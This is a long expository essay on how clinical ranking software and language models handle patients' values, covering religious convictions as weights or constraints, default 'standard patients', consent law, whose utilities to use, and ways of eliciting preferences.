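Another flaw in the total score is that four of the 12 statements, worth 16 of the 48 points, belong to the faith part. An atheist who answers "not at all" to all four can't score above 32, however meaningful and peaceful her life is. *Measurement of Spiritual Wellbeing in an Australian Hospital Population Using the Functional* found higher scores among religious patients, but some of that difference comes from the questionnaire's content. The same study found that the questionnaire worked better without its last statement, "I know that whatever happens with my illness, things will be okay." A dying patient might agree with that because she trusts God or because nobody has told her the prognosis.

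Faith can also be a way of coping rather than something a treatment improves. *Spiritual quality of life and spiritual coping* finds that some of the WHOQOL-SRPB's questions measure how well someone's spiritual life is going, while others measure how much it helps them cope. Only the first group seems to measure an outcome. A hip replacement may let a woman get back to her mosque, but it won't usually change how much she relies on God.

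### When a weight works

A developer can deal with a patient's faith in three ways. The system can give spiritual well-being a weight and add it to each option's score. It can treat a religious conviction as a constraint that removes conflicting options from the ranking, whatever their scores. Or it can rank the options on health alone and let the patient weigh religious considerations.

An AI system can represent many religious wishes as a numerical weight in its ranking. For example, a dying man may want to be alert enough to pray with his family. More morphine would ease his pain but make him drowsy. A ranking based on EQ-5D would probably place more morphine higher, because the questionnaire has a question about pain but none about prayer. The man would accept moderate pain to stay awake, but not agony. He is trading pain relief against alertness, and a weight can describe that trade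 reasonably well.

### A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood

Jehovah's Witnesses believe that the Bible forbids blood transfusion, and many refuse one even when they expect to die without it. In a hypothetical case, a 40-year-old Witness is bleeding heavily after an accident. With a transfusion, she would almost certainly live and could expect another 40 QALYs. Without one, she has a one in four chance of surviving, so her expected total is 10 QALYs.

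Suppose the system subtracts 20 QALYs for the spiritual harm of a transfusion. The transfusion scores 40 − 20 = 20, compared with 10 for refusing, so the system recommends it. Her 80-year-old mother, also a Witness, was in the same accident. She could expect 8 QALYs with a transfusion and 2 without, so for her the transfusion scores 8 − 20 = −12 and refusing ranks first. Both women refused blood for the same reason, but the system recommends against the daughter's choice and not the mother's because the daughter has more years to lose.

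The developer could raise the penalty to 1,000 QALYs, more than anyone could gain by living longer. That fixes the ranking for both women after the accident, but not every case. Suppose the daughter later needs an operation during which one patient in 1,000 needs a transfusion, and the surgeon will operate only if she agrees in advance to have one if needed. A treatment without blood would give her 2 QALYs fewer. The expected penalty for the operation is 1,000 / 1,000 = 1 QALY, so it still ranks 1 QALY ahead, even though she believes it is wrong to agree to a transfusion she will probably never need.

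An infinite penalty is too strict. Any option with even a slight chance of a transfusion would score minus infinity, including going to a hospital where a nurse might give her blood by mistake. She may be willing to take that risk. Her conviction is about what she agrees to, and a penalty on everything that might happen to her doesn't distinguish a transfusion she agrees to from one given by mistake.

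A questionnaire about spiritual well-being would do no better. If doctors gave her blood while she was unconscious, she might decide she had done nothing wrong and report a lot of inner peace six months later. The system would then record no spiritual loss, even though the doctors had done what she told them not to do.

A constraint describes her refusal much more accurately. The system removes every option that requires her to accept blood, then ranks the rest on health. This can help her, because the remaining options may include drugs that reduce bleeding, or a machine that collects her own blood during surgery and returns it. Witnesses differ on whether they accept some of these, so she has to specify the constraint herself, in detail. A system that inferred it from the word "Witness" in her record could remove a treatment she would have accepted.

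Constraints are also more dangerous than weights when they are wrong. If a patient says she would "rather avoid" a transfusion and the system treats this as an absolute refusal, the mistake could kill her. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether any improvement in her chance of survival would change her mind. If she says she would accept blood to raise her chance from 25% to 95%, a weight describes her better. The system should also keep the removed option on the screen, with the survival figures and the reason it was removed, so that she can see what the refusal costs and withdraw it if she wants to. (Whether she has the mental capacity to refuse is a separate question, which no ranking can answer.)

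Leaving religion outside the score works less well for her. A list labelled "best for survival" would put the transfusion first, which is at least accurate, and she could cross it out. But the second option might be an operation that is safe only when blood is available. The system would then have to rank everything again without blood, which amounts to applying her constraint late.

### A patient whose faith favours more treatment

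Religious conviction can also lead people to ask for more treatment. A study of patients with advanced cancer prompted *Jesus Practiced Advance Care Planning*, an article by a Christian palliative care researcher. In the study, patients who relied heavily on religion to cope were less likely to have an advance care plan, which records the treatment a person wants if they become too ill to say. They were also more likely to seek intensive life-prolonging care in their last week.

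The study measured how much patients relied on their faith, so it doesn't justify guessing a patient's wishes from the religion on the admission form. The link also doesn't show why they wanted the treatment. They might have hoped for a miracle, thought that only God may decide when a life ends, or never had a frank conversation about dying.

In *It doesn’t exist…*, an interview study of palliative care patients and caregivers from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds, many participants preferred to focus on faith, which they associated with hope, rather than on medical futility, which they associated with giving up. Some implied that God knew better than their doctors or would help them heal. One participant scolded herself for saying "cancer", which she believed would anger God, and introduced bad news about her condition with "according to the report".

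Suppose a man with these beliefs has advanced cancer and failing lungs. With comfort care he would live about 20 days at a utility of 0.5, or 10 quality-adjusted days. On a ventilator in intensive care he would live about 30 days at a utility of 0.2, or 6 quality-adjusted days, so comfort care ranks first.

The system could give extra weight to each day he is alive, because he regards life itself as a gift from God. The ventilator then ranks first if the extra value per day is more than 0.4. This weighting describes him fairly if he would want to stop at some point, for example if he had shown no improvement after two weeks. If the system instead added his score on the FACIT-Sp, which measures spiritual well-being, it would probably push comfort care even further ahead, contrary to his religious convictions. He has a better chance of feeling peaceful in a hospice bed with his family around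 him than sedated on a ventilator.

He might say instead that no circumstances would make him agree to stop. A constraint could then remove the option of comfort care alone from his list, but it couldn't put the ventilator at the top if nobody will provide it. Doctors can always respect the Witness's refusal by withholding the treatment. To do what this man asks, they need an intensive care bed, which another patient may need more, and they may believe that the ventilator will only prolong his dying. His request deserves serious consideration, but it doesn't bind the hospital the way a refusal does.

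The third approach, a ranking on health alone, does less damage here than it did for the Witness. None of this patient's options depends on the one he rejects, so the rest of the ranking still makes sense if he disagrees with the top choice. But he should know that even a ranking on health alone assumes a day on a ventilator is worth only 0.2, which he may not accept.

His hope for a miracle shouldn't change the survival estimates under any of the three approaches. The system can present the estimates as what happened to similar patients, much as the woman in the interviews said "according to the report", so he can believe the figures and still hope to be an exception.

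### What language models do with plural values

Many people will put such questions to a chatbot rather than to software with explicit weights. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tests how language models handle health questions on which people's values differ. It has 13,601 written situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions, taken from moral dilemmas, health surveys and opinion polls. It measures whether a model covers the range of values that bear on a situation, can answer from a particular point of view when asked, and gives answers that match the spread of opinion in a population.

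For the situation "abstain from vaccination", the values an answer should cover include health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. Another program checks each sentence of the model's answer for each value. The eight models did poorly. The best, Gemma-7B, covered about 41% of the values when instructed to reflect different perspectives. ChatGPT covered 27% without that instruction and 32% with it. A method in which several specialised models contribute to the answer lowered ChatGPT's figure to 18%.

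These percentages should be read with some caution. Shetty and colleagues found that longer answers tended to score higher, since each extra sentence is another chance to mention a value. People who checked a tenth of the items judged only about 80% of those to be about health. The models, which also included versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, are now several generations old.

The test also doesn't closely match the Witness's problem, because an answer could earn credit for mentioning religious freedom and still tell her to have the transfusion. Researchers still use VITAL to evaluate newer methods for making models reflect more values, including those in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) and *VISPA* (2026), so good results for those methods would need the same caution.

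*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2, by making them choose between two defensible recommendations for a patient, and inferred how much weight each model gives to the four principles of medical ethics. None of the four is spiritual, so a religious refusal would presumably come under autonomy. The advantage is that nobody has to judge the religion. But this method measures respect for the refusal as a weight, and a model that gives autonomy a high weight on average could still recommend a blood transfusion when the patient is young.

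The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of clinicians, patient advocates and technology companies, wants developers to look beyond the usual benchmarks. Its *Ensuring Health AI Supports Human Flourishing* (2025) announced a work group of ethicists, religious leaders, technologists and health professionals to explore a framework for training and evaluating large models around human flourishing "as defined by individuals", including its spiritual side. CHAI gives the example of a young woman who uses an AI agent for mental health problems linked to drug dependence and worries that it doesn't share her values.

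Letting individuals define flourishing avoids the dispute over definitions that delayed WHO's Executive Board. It also makes a shared test harder to write, because the same advice could be right for one user and wrong for another. A test could still check whether a model prompts the user to state their convictions and whether its recommendations then respect them.

### Should a health system score spiritual goods at all?

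A secular critic might say that hospitals and insurers should not consider spiritual well-being at all, because citizens disagree about religion and a public health system that awards points for faith is taking sides. Derek Yach, a former WHO official, had a similar concern. He thought the proposed definition might conflict with the separation of church and state in the United States. When researchers in Australia were developing an HIV version of WHO's quality-of-life survey, some gay men who had suffered from the Catholic church's hostility were also disturbed by the idea of bringing religion into their health.

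Some believers also object, because they think a score for spiritual well-being reduces their faith to a way of coping with illness. The Buddhists in one British focus group even had trouble with the statement that inner peace is highly desirable.

One reply is that leaving religion out isn't neutral either. A system that considers pain relief but not religious practice will recommend more morphine to a dying man who wants to stay awake to pray, and he may reasonably feel that it favors other people's values over his. Another reply is that a hospital can respect a conviction without endorsing it. Removing blood transfusions from a Jehovah's Witness's list of options makes no claim about what the Bible forbids, and the hospital could do the same for an atheist who refused blood for her own reasons.

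The secular objection is much more convincing when one patient's score affects what another receives. If an insurer gave extra points to a treatment that lets someone attend Mass, a believer could move ahead of an equally sick neighbour who wants to watch football. The insurer can avoid this by counting the ability to leave the house, which both need. When a system ranks options for one patient only, that patient can decide how much Mass should count without taking anything from the neighbour.

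## The standard patient and whose values fill the gaps

A system often has to rank a patient's options before the patient has said what matters to them. A urologist preparing for a clinic may have a 62-year-old man's age, scans and blood tests, but not know how he feels about sex or about living with an untreated cancer. The software still needs a probability that the cancer will spread and a utility for erectile dysfunction, so it has to take both from data on other people. Its standard patient is the body and preferences it assumes in this way.

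Leaving a value blank doesn't avoid this, because the software then ranks surgery as though the loss cost the man nothing.

Four standard patients are common: the average body in trial data, the average respondent to a utility survey, the "reasonable patient" of consent law, and the patient implied by the feedback that trained a language model. One system can combine several, for example by taking probabilities from a trial and utilities from a survey.

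### The average body in the data

About 10% of people with non-small-cell lung cancer respond to drugs called tyrosine kinase inhibitors. Among those whose tumours have a mutation in the EGFR gene, who make up 10 to 15% of Western patients, nearly 70% respond. A system that used only the first figure would rank these drugs low for everyone. That would be right for most patients, but those with the mutation would miss a treatment that would probably help them.

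Azhir, Murphy and Estiri (2025), in *The Average Patient Fallacy*, use this example to argue that medical AI neglects rare patients because of how developers train it. Developers usually make a model's average error as small as possible over all the patients in the data. Each patient counts once, so common conditions dominate. Suppose a fraction π of patients have a rare form of an illness, and every patient pulls the model towards the right answer equally hard. Then

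pull of the rare patients / pull of the common patients = π / (1 − π)

If one patient in 200 has the rare form, the ratio of rare to common cases is 1 to 199. Azhir and colleagues treat this ratio as an upper limit on the influence of rare patients. That isn't quite right, because if the model gets those patients badly wrong, each of them produces a larger correction. But each correction would have to be about 200 times as large as one from a common case to balance the common cases.

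The paper opens with the case of a healthy 23-year-old woman whose lungs failed after she took Bactrim, an antibiotic, for acne. The hospital's early-warning software had been trained mostly on lung failure caused by sepsis, pneumonia and injury, and it never raised an alert. The paper argues from cases like this one and reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how often such software failures happen.

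One of its remedies is to report a model's accuracy on common and rare cases separately. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The Average Patient Fallacy* (2025), a plain-language version, gives the example of a model that is 95% accurate on typical cases and 60% accurate on rare ones, a gap that a single overall figure would hide. Another remedy is to change what the model minimises:

error on common cases + λ × error on rare cases

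A larger λ makes rare cases count for more, and a further constraint keeps accuracy on common cases from falling below a set level. Azhir and colleagues ask who decides that giant cell myocarditis, a rare and often rapidly fatal inflammation of the heart, deserves a λ of 10 while another rare condition gets 2. They call this choice political, and want clinicians, patient representatives, health economists and ethicists to make it together and write down their reasons. Anyone who wants λ close to zero would have to justify it.

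So value judgements affect the probabilities as well as the utilities. A developer who sets λ decides whose illness the system may get wrong.

Few people match the average body in every respect. Laboratories often set the normal range for a test so that 5% of people without symptoms fall outside it. If such a person takes ten independent tests, the chance of at least one abnormal result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and with 25 tests it is about 72%. Catita, Águas and Morgado (2020) give slightly higher figures in *Normality in medicine* and consider this a major limitation of any statistical definition of normality. A system that tried to bring every result back into range would find something to treat in most healthy people if they took enough tests.

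### The average respondent to a survey

Most people whose answers go into an EQ-5D value set are fairly healthy and are imagining what illness would be like. The value for each health state is an average, which represents people poorly when they disagree sharply.

For example, suppose surgery for throat cancer gives nine years without natural speech and radiotherapy gives seven years with it. Surgery ranks first only if u, the utility of life without natural speech, is above about 0.78. If half of patients put u at 0.95 and the other half put it at 0.55, the mean is 0.75, which is no patient's actual value. Using that mean, the system scores surgery at 9 × 0.75 = 6.75 and radiotherapy at 7, so it recommends radiotherapy to everyone.

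| How patients get their treatment | QALYs for a patient with u = 0.95 | QALYs for a patient with u = 0.55 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system uses the mean, so everyone has radiotherapy | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Everyone has surgery | 8.55 | 4.95 | 6.75 |
| The system asks each patient | 8.55 (surgery) | 7 (radiotherapy) | 7.775 |

Asking each patient gains an average of 0.775 QALYs per patient, or about nine months in full health. The patients who don't much mind losing their natural speech gain 1.55 QALYs each. The others gain nothing because they get the same treatment as before.

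If the system uses the mean, a slightly different sample of survey respondents could also reverse the advice to every patient, even if no patient had changed their mind. If 60% of patients, rather than 50%, put u at 0.95, the mean rises to 0.79, surgery scores 7.11, and the system recommends surgery to everyone. The remaining 40% would then get 4.95 QALYs each when they could have had 7.

Asking is worthwhile even if it isn't very accurate. If the questions misclassify a fraction e of each group, the average falls to 7.775 − 1.8e, which stays above 7 until about 43% of patients are misclassified.

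Averaging does no harm when all patients' values fall on the same side of the point where the ranking changes. If half of patients put u at 0.85 and half at 0.95, surgery ranks first for all of them and the system can safely use 0.90. The mean is also the right figure for a decision that has to be the same for everyone. A health service that could afford to offer only one of the two treatments would do better with radiotherapy, at 7 QALYs per patient compared with 6.75 for surgery, provided that a QALY counts equally whoever gets it. Economists developed value sets largely for decisions like this. A system that advises a single patient doesn't have to rank the options the same way for everyone, so it has less reason to use the mean.

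### The reasonable patient in law

Doctors have long had to guess what strangers would want to know. In 1972 a US federal appeals court heard the case of a 19-year-old who had spinal surgery for severe pain between his shoulder blades and was left with permanent disabilities. Hong Kong Polytechnic University's case summary, *Canterbury v Spence*, says that he didn't ask about the risks and that his mother heard the operation was no more serious than any other.

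When the D.C. Circuit decided *Canterbury v Spence*, most American courts judged a doctor's warnings by what other doctors usually said. The judges rejected that standard because it left the patient's right to decide in the hands of the medical profession. They accepted that the ideal rule would require a doctor to mention every risk that the particular patient would consider significant. But a doctor can't read minds, so they instead required a doctor to mention a risk if a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would probably consider it significant.

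The best-known British case on this test began when a doctor did not tell an expectant mother about a 9 to 10% risk of a serious complication during the birth. According to the Legal Action Group's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the doctor kept quiet because most women who heard about the risk would choose a caesarean, which the doctor believed was not in their interests.

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court endorsed a two-part test from an Australian case. A risk matters if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. A risk of losing sight in one eye would matter to anyone, but it mattered far more to the patient in the Australian case because she was already blind in the other.

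This is a good model for software. A system can start from a standard patient and adjust for what the notes show about the actual patient. If her records show that she is blind in one eye, the system shouldn't use the average person's utility for losing the sight of an eye.

The judges also warned against treating silence as a preference. Patients who know the least about a risk are the least able to ask about it, and many feel intimidated by doctors. If a patient leaves the "what matters to you" box empty, the software has almost no information about her and no grounds to assume she agrees with the default.

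But the law uses its standard patient to decide what a doctor must mention, which is much easier than ranking treatments. Mentioning one risk too many usually takes a minute of the appointment. A ranking has to put one treatment first, and reasonable people disagree about which. Someone who rates life without natural speech at 0.95 and someone who rates it at 0.55 can both be reasonable, and both would want to know that surgery takes away the natural voice. A developer can therefore use the reasonable patient standard to decide which outcomes to show, but not how much weight to give them.

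The American court also used the general test to decide whether a proper warning would have made a difference, which a patient who sues has to show. The judges asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have done rather than rely on what the patient says, because after an injury she can only guess and may be bitter. Under this rule, a patient with unusual priorities could lose even if she would have refused the operation. The judges had a practical excuse, since they could question her only after the operation. Software that ranks her options usually runs before it, when she can still say what she wants before she knows how it turned out.

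### The patient behind a language model's feedback

The people who rated a language model's answers had some idea of what good advice looks like and whom it was for. Yu and colleagues note that the contractors who helped train InstructGPT had to pass a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. That may well have made the model more polite to a wider range of users, but someone can be sensitive to other groups' preferences without knowing what it is like to live without a larynx.

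An instruction can also replace this implied patient, as Yu and colleagues showed in three sessions with GPT-4 about the 14-year-old boy. Told to act as his endocrinologist, GPT-4 wrote to his insurer to request the hormone. The letter described his height as a significant deviation and argued that his bone age, a year ahead of his actual age, left little time to act. As the insurer, it refused the request and cited the same bone age as evidence that he was growing as expected. As his parents, it wrote the boy a loving letter about why he didn't need treatment.

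The demonstration is less striking because two of the three instructions specified the conclusion. The endocrinologist's instruction was to seek approval for the treatment, and the parents' was to discourage their son. Only the insurer's left the decision open. Still, the model produced a plausible medical argument for each side from the same facts, and a reader who saw only one letter would have had trouble telling that the conclusion came before the argument. The model never answered as the boy himself.

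The standard patient behind a hospital chatbot's answers can therefore depend on hidden instructions written by whoever installed the chatbot. GPT-4 is also an old model, and only tests of current models can show which assumptions shape their answers when nobody has given them a role.

### The patient's own values

Patients are normally the best people to supply their own values, because they will have to live with the result. The throat cancer calculation shows how much patients can lose when a system doesn't ask. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, also tells doctors that the patient weighs the options, along with any non-medical issues that matter to the patient.

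The developer still needs a default for when the patient hasn't said what she wants. She may be unconscious, or the system may have to produce a first list before her appointment. (In a genuine emergency, the D.C. Circuit judges said, doctors should try to get a relative's consent and go ahead without it if there is no time.) She may have no settled view about a condition she has never had, or she may be too tired to want to form one. Once she gives her answers, they should replace the default.

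### People who have the condition, or the public

The obvious alternatives are people who already live with the condition and members of the general public. Health economists have argued about these two groups for decades, because the choice changes which treatments look worth paying for. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) collects the arguments from 82 articles. Official bodies also disagree. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service on what to fund, recommends using the public's values, while Sweden's benefits agency prefers the values of people living with the condition.

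People who live with a disability or illness tend to rate their lives higher than the public does. In *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017) report that the gap is largest when people value their own current health. Mental illness may be an exception, since some evidence suggests that people who have experienced it rate it as worse than the public does.

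Patients and the public also weight the parts of health differently. In one comparison, patients across eight conditions deducted more from the health score for anxiety and depression than the public did, and less for pain and limited mobility. Suppose a woman has depression and a bad hip, and can treat only one this year. A system that switched from the public's values to the patients' would tend to rank treatment for depression higher on her list.

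An invented example shows how much the gap in overall ratings can matter. A woman has a disability and ten years to live. One treatment would cure the disability but not extend her life, and another would give her ten more years with the disability. The public rates her state at 0.5, while people with the disability rate it at 0.8.

| Whose utility | Cure, ten years | Longer life, twenty years | Ranked first |
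|---|---|---|---|
| The public (0.5) | 10 QALYs | 10 QALYs | A tie |
| People with the disability (0.8) | 10 QALYs | 16 QALYs | Longer life |

Some writers defend one source of values because it helps patients. Judging by the table, this argument can't settle which source to use, because each favours patients in some cases. Low values make a cure look more worthwhile, and high values make extra years look more worthwhile. Helgesson and colleagues dismiss the argument on the simpler ground that benefiting someone doesn't make a value more accurate.

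### Why the ratings differ

Part of the gap comes from healthy people misjudging illness. When they imagine blindness, they tend to think about the shock of going blind rather than the years of being blind. They also focus on what they would lose and overlook much that wouldn't change, such as friendships, music or a good dinner.

Surveys of patients have problems too. Those who are coping worst may be too ill or too unhappy to take part, which would make the average look better than it is. Large surveys also reach few very sick people. In a Chinese study of about 120,000 people who rated their own health, 87% reported no problems on any EQ-5D question. Someone who has been ill for 20 years may also find full health as hard to imagine as a healthy person finds illness. And people understand the questions differently. Brazier and colleagues mention someone with a spinal cord injury who took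 "walking" to mean getting about in a wheelchair.

The most disputed cause is adaptation, the way people get used to a condition. Some adaptation is an achievement. A cyclist who loses the use of his legs may take up a wheelchair sport and, over the years, become better at many things than he ever expected. Few people think a system should ignore that. Other people report a higher quality of life because they have lowered their expectations, deny how limited they are, or no longer remember what full health was like. Brazier and colleagues consider these forms of adaptation less desirable, and say that relying only on patients' own ratings means accepting both kinds.

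Helgesson and colleagues report a comparison, discussed by the philosopher Jonathan Wolff, with a happy slave who prefers slavery to freedom. Slavery still damages his real interests, so his contentment is a poor guide to how good his life is. The comparison seems fair for someone like Lalumera's cleaner with bronchitis, who says she feels fairly well but works nights because she can't afford to stop. It is much less fair to the former cyclist, who has found other activities he values. A stranger's fear of ending up in a wheelchair is not enough evidence that he is mistaken about his own life.

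For a patient choosing a treatment, adaptation is partly a matter of prediction. Suppose people who lose their natural speech typically rate the first year at 0.6 and each of the next eight at 0.85. Surgery then scores 0.6 + (8 × 0.85) = 7.4 QALYs and ranks ahead of radiotherapy. If the system instead used 0.6 for all nine years, because that is how people rate the loss before they experience it, surgery would score 5.4 and rank second. If most people do get used to the loss, the patient ought to know that. But she can reasonably reply that she doesn't want to become someone who no longer minds being unable to sing, and it isn't obvious that the system should overrule her.

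Using patients' values creates a different problem when the score decides who gets treated. A person who has worked hard to adapt to their condition would appear to gain less from a cure than someone who has made no such effort, so the score would penalise them for coping.

### Which of the two makes the better default

Helgesson and colleagues tentatively conclude that people with experience of a condition are the more accurate source, mainly because they know more about it. They also point out that patients usually rate their health higher than the public does, which makes treatments that would improve it look less worthwhile. This counts against the suspicion that patients exaggerate to get more resources.

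In their review, they criticize the popular argument that taxpayers should supply the values because taxpayers fund health care. They point out that this argument is about who should have a say over spending, which is a different question. Taxpayers may have every right to decide how much goes to cancer care without knowing anything about life after cancer. The argument is even weaker for a system that helps one person choose between two treatments her insurer already covers.

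For individual advice, then, people who have the condition seem like the better default. But a patient with newly diagnosed throat cancer isn't one of them yet, because she still has her voice. Many people who have lost their voices chose surgery, perhaps because they minded the loss less than others would, so their ratings of life without a voice may be too high for her. A developer could reduce this bias by including people who had the operation because they had no real alternative.

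As a compromise for public spending decisions, Brazier and colleagues suggest informing the public before asking them to value health states. In one study, members of the public valued three states of rheumatoid arthritis more highly after hearing recordings of patients describing how they had adapted. In another, 15 people valued 41 health states five times over six months and discussed them as a group, but the discussion made no significant difference. That group heard nothing about how patients rate their own lives, so information may matter more than discussion. But Brazier and colleagues admit that the first study shows only that the listeners' values moved closer to those of patients, and that it is hard to prove the listeners were better informed.

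### Clinicians

Clinicians know more about the range of outcomes than most patients do. An experienced surgeon has seen hundreds of patients before and after the same operation, including some who regretted it. Researchers have relied on this kind of knowledge to measure the harm that diseases do. According to *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health*, medical experts supplied the disease values for one such measure, the disability-adjusted life year.

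Seeing patients in a clinic is different from living as one, though. The clinicians who overestimated how many laryngectomy patients would accept a shorter life had seen many such patients. A clinician may also know what patients prefer and still substitute a judgement about what is good for them, as the doctor in the Montgomery case did.

Clinicians don't share the same values either. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* introduces a 2026 paper led by Isaac Kohane, one of Yu's co-authors. One of its cases is a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia who is refusing food supplements. When asked whether to feed her by tube against her will, 47% of clinicians put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing harm first. A developer who adopted "the clinicians' view" would have to impose a bare majority's preference on everyone else's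 patients. Using only one clinician makes the problem worse. When Kohane compared three language models' decisions about which of two simulated patients to prioritise, he used his own judgement as the standard, acting as a "one-person expert panel".

### Payers and hospitals

Whoever pays for care can make a reasonable case for influencing the ranking. Money spent on one patient is not available for another, and neither a patient nor her doctor can easily see who goes without. The UK Supreme Court judges also recognised that the treatment a doctor can offer depends partly on budget decisions made by non-clinicians.

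Kohane's 2026 paper illustrates the danger with a hypothetical 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A system owned by a hospital that earns a fee for each service recommends an MRI scan because it could rule out a rare but serious cause. An insurer's system recommends waiting, since physiotherapy might help him recover faster. A doctor could defend either recommendation, and each also benefits the system's owner financially.

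The man can't detect the influence by checking the medical facts, because both systems may have them right. Neither system considers how he feels about having a scan. If he has had cancer before, he may think a scan is worth having for his peace of mind. If he hates hospitals and his back is already improving, he may prefer to wait. Each system would give the right advice in only one of these cases, because its advice doesn't depend on his history or preferences.

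Insurers already use AI in decisions about whether to authorise care. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports a 2023 class action accusing UnitedHealthcare, a large US insurer, of denying claims with a flawed algorithm. In the same article, Kohane estimates that a 3% fall in authorisations across the whole system could redirect billions of dollars. An insurer could therefore profit from a small change to an authorisation threshold, and few patients would notice the change.

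A payer can limit spending without changing the utilities. If an insurer won't fund an MRI scan for new back pain, the system can mark the scan as not covered and show where it would otherwise have ranked. The patient then knows that the obstacle is money and can appeal or pay for it himself. If the insurer instead lowers the value the system assigns to an early diagnosis until the scan drops down the list, the patient will probably conclude that he doesn't need it.

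### Developers

Developers have the weakest claim to set the values, since they will not live with the results, treat the patient or pay the bill. They also have commercial reasons to please the hospitals and insurers that buy their products. Yet when nobody else chooses the default, the developer's choice stands, and often a programmer made that choice because the software needed some number to run.

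The best argument for letting developers choose the default is consistency. Urologists may each use a different default, while a developer can publish one, test it and correct it. But the developer can do this just as well with numbers supplied by patients.

Kohane and his co-authors propose a label for clinical AI that would show users whether a system leans towards intervention or restraint, for instance, or towards autonomy or the prevention of harm. It would help the hospital choosing between two systems for back pain. Basu (2026) points out in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* that the proposal came before anyone had the data to fill in such a label, so for now there is little to print on it.

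## Finding out what the patient wants

Asking the 62-year-old man with prostate cancer what he wants may not be enough to replace the system's default values with his own. He may misunderstand what monitoring involves, he may never have weighed the risk of his cancer spreading against the risk of losing his sex life, and he may want his wife to decide.

### Wishes, preferences and who decides

Suppose the patient says, "I just want it out." If he thinks monitoring means doing nothing until the cancer kills him, this stated wish rests on a mistake. His urologist can explain what monitoring involves and how few men in ProtecT died of the cancer, whether they were assigned to surgery or monitoring. Whichever option he wants after that is his informed preference. He may still give the same answer in the same words, so the urologist should check that he understands by asking him to describe both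 options before entering his answer in the software.

He might instead say, "You choose, doctor." This is a wish about who decides. *Taxonomy of Patient Preferences* (Kuperman, Nanji and colleagues, 2023) lists such wishes separately from preferences about treatment. Software that recorded his answer as "no preference" would use its defaults, although he may care a lot about the outcome and only want someone else to weigh the options. The urologist can agree to choose and still ask him what matters to him.

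A system shouldn't guess this wish from a patient's background. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, a 2026 review, reports that most older Korean and Japanese adults would rather leave medical decisions to their families. But the 60 family members in Japan surveyed for *Families’ Experiences of Surrogate Decision-Making and Challenges of Shared Decision-Making* differed on what role they wanted. Twenty-six wanted to decide jointly with the doctor, 17 wanted the doctor to decide and 17 wanted to decide themselves.

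### From the conversation to the ranking

The urologist should describe each option using the same outcomes and the same number of people. Compared with 100 men who are monitored, about 5 fewer of 100 men who have surgery will have cancer that has spread after 15 years, and about 32 more will have erectile dysfunction after six years. Before showing any ranking, he should then ask an open question, such as "What matters most to you over the next few years?" A list of outcomes to tick would not reveal that the man looks after his ill wife.

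If the man won't have an operation while his wife needs him, the system treats that as a constraint, removes immediate surgery and ranks the rest. It uses other answers to weigh outcomes against each other. Surgery ranks first only if the cancer spreading is more than about seven times as bad for him as erectile dysfunction. Hardly anyone could say whether it is seven times as bad or five, but he can probably say whether he would accept erectile dysfunction in 32 more men out of 100 to prevent the cancer from spreading in 5. The system can use that answer to decide which option to put first.

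The system should then show the patient how his answer affected the ranking: "Surgery ranks first because you said you would accept that trade-off. If you would not, monitoring ranks first."

He also needs a chance to say that the result doesn't fit him. One check is to change the numbers. Suppose the software has recorded that he regards spread as ten times as bad as erectile dysfunction. If surgery spared only 2 men in 100 from spread, he should prefer monitoring, because 2 × 10 is less than 32. If he would still choose surgery, either ten is too low or he cares about something the calculation leaves out, such as the worry of living with an untreated cancer.

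Somebody also has to use what patients say they want. Kuperman and colleagues found that most records of patients' preferences are free text, which other software can't easily read. They warn that patients become frustrated and mistrustful when their preferences are collected but not used. Language models may add to this problem, since Basu found that they acknowledged patients' stated values in every trial but changed their recommendations only modestly.

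### Comparing the methods

Researchers have many formal methods to elicit, or find out, a person's values or preferences. Fusiak, Wolkenstein and Hoffmann (2025), in *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making*, compared five of them in a German online survey. Participants imagined that they had a severe disease that would gradually disable them, and that they could choose from three treatments that differed in effectiveness, side effects and how patients take them. After trying each method, they rated their agreement with several statements about it from 1 (don't agree at all) to 5 (fully agree). Of the 258 people who started the survey, 123 finished.

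| Method | What the person does | "I was able to express which type of treatment I prefer" | "I find this method too complex" | "I hope this method will be used" with my doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct weighting | Divides 100 points among the features of a treatment | 3.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Best-worst scaling | Picks the most and least important feature from a small set | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Time trade-off | Gives up years of life for full health | 3.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
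| Standard gamble | Accepts a risk of death for a chance of full health | 3.6 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| PAPRIKA | Chooses between pairs of imaginary treatments | 4.0 | 2.1 | 3.8 |

PAPRIKA is a form of discrete choice, in which people choose between options with different features and software calculates how much each feature matters to them. It presents the options in pairs that differ in only two features. For example, a participant might choose between a more effective treatment given as a monthly infusion and a less effective one taken as daily pills.

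People liked this method best, and on average they found it no more complex than the time trade-off or the standard gamble. The two easiest methods scored worst for expressing a preference, which suggests that a few extra minutes are worthwhile. In their comments, three people called the time trade-off and standard gamble too theoretical or psychologically burdensome.

These participants probably coped better than many patients would. About 88% had a university degree or had finished the kind of school that leads to one. The people in poor or very poor health tended to find the methods more complex, but there were only 12 of them. Everyone was choosing a treatment for an imaginary disease, and seven people said they struggled with this.

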